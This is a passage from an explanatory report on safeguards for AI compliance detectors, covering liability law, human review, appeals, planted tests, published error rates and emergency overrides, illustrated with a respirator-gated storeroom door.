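A new EU product liability law covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a defective detector misses someone and a machine injures them, they can claim compensation from the detector's maker, and a court may presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence. The law covers injuries and damaged property but not wrongful fines, which drivers have to contest with the authority that issued them.

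On the building site, the camera's maker should be held responsible if the camera misses bare heads in conditions it was sold for. The company should be held responsible for the container and for withdrawing its inspector. It would be unfair to blame the supervisor alone for excluding the crew if the only alternative was to check 48 false alerts a day. Investigators need a record of the software version, the alarm threshold and every change to either to settle such questions.

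### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before a penalty | False accusations | Staff time |
| Appeals | Wrong penalties that reviewers approved | Innocent people have to prove their case |
| Graded responses | Harsh reactions to false alarms | People get time to ignore the rule |
| Random checks by people | Missed breaches, false logs and poor stand-ins for safety | Inspectors' wages |
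| Planted test breaches | A detector that has stopped working | Staff time, and care to keep the test safe |
| Published error rates | Errors that only the operator knows about | More disputes, and hints for cheats |
| Separate accident figures | Good compliance without better safety | Years of waiting, because accidents are rare |
| Recorded emergency override | A wrong block | Everyday use |

**Human review** is practical when the AI has already discarded most cases. Reviewing 20,000 pictures at ten seconds each takes about 56 hours. But reviewers sometimes approve the AI's mistakes, as one did with the Dutch driver who was scratching his head, and they never see the breaches the AI missed.

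**Appeals** correct only the errors that people contest. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, and a later state review of about 22,000 cases found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. Many people had missed the deadline to appeal because they never saw the notice. When an appeal succeeds, the authority should therefore refund that person and check other cases for the same error.

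**Graded responses** are popular with drivers. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports a survey in which most people who had received attention reminders found them helpful. Most respondents thought lockouts would make them feel safer once they understood the purpose. The Autopilot drivers' behaviour suggests that a car should also count how often it gives the first warning. Varying the delay might help, because drivers could not learn how long it is.

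**Random checks** are the best way to find what the system overlooks. An inspector at the south entrance would see the four bareheaded workers on the first morning, and might also notice undone chin straps. The checks have to be unpredictable. In the 2026 Roadcheck, an annual North American inspection campaign, inspectors checked 53,271 drivers and ordered 146 (about one in 365) off the road for tampering with logs, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations*. However, the organisers announce the dates in advance, so drivers who tamper with their logs can avoid driving on those days.

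**Planted tests** can show how badly a protection works. In 2015, ABC News in the United States reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. On the building site, someone could walk through each entrance bareheaded every morning, before reaching the dangerous area. If the camera normally detects 95 percent of bare heads, it would miss three tests in a row by chance only once in 8,000 times:

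0.05³ = 0.000125.

Three tests would therefore expose a blocked camera almost at once. They are much less likely to reveal a gradual decline, because a camera that detects only 80 percent of test cases would still pass all three about half the time. The tests should also include new helmets and other equipment before workers use them.

**Published error rates** need to cover missed breaches as well as false alarms, or an operator could improve its figures by raising the alarm threshold. Someone other than the supplier should measure these rates. In Baltimore, the public learned of the speed cameras' errors only when a newspaper revealed a confidential audit.

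Accident figures kept separate from compliance figures would have shown that logging devices in trucks were improving compliance without reducing crashes. An employer should take accident figures from insurance claims or medical records where possible, because workers and managers who fear the consequences may leave injuries out of the company's own reports.

### When people need to override the system

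The strongest evidence on overrides comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of these warnings and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often reasonable, but it also became a habit.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stricter warning in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. It blocked nearly every attempt to combine the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent under the usual procedure. But the block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, and the hospitals' ethics boards stopped the trial early.

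Suppose a chemical plant has a storeroom that may fill with toxic gas, and a camera unlocks the door only for people wearing a respirator. If the same check applies to people leaving, a worker whose respirator has come off cannot escape. The door should therefore always open from the inside, without depending on the AI.

To discourage misuse, US building codes allow some exit doors to stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes the bar, while an alarm sounds. These doors must open at once if the fire alarm goes off or the power fails. Fifteen seconds could be too long in toxic gas, so the storeroom door should open immediately and sound an alarm.

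People must also be able to find the override. The Chinese recall covered nearly three million Teslas whose emergency door handles were hard to see and use after a crash because they were similar in colour to the surrounding trim. China will ban concealed door handles from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *EV brands including Tesla recall record 4.3 million vehicles in China* (2026).

Entry is harder to decide. A rescuer may need to reach a colleague who has collapsed inside, and the camera may not recognise the rescuer's breathing apparatus. The plant could put an emergency button beside the door that opens it, sounds an alarm and records who pressed it. But if workers enter 300 times a day and the camera wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, it blocks six properly equipped people every day. Over 250 working days, that makes

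300 × 0.02 × 250 = 1,500 wrong blocks a year.

If a real emergency happens once a year, nearly every press of the button will be routine. People nearby will stop reacting to the alarm, and a worker without a respirator can press the button too. Punishing people for using the button would reduce routine presses, but it might also make a rescuer hesitate.

It is better to remove the everyday reasons for pressing the button. If the camera wrongly rejected only one person in 10,000, it would block seven or eight people a year by mistake, and a supervisor could look into every use of the button. Until the camera is that accurate, a worker it rejects could call a colleague to check the respirator and open the door. That takes a minute or two, which is acceptable for routine work, and it leaves the button for emergencies.
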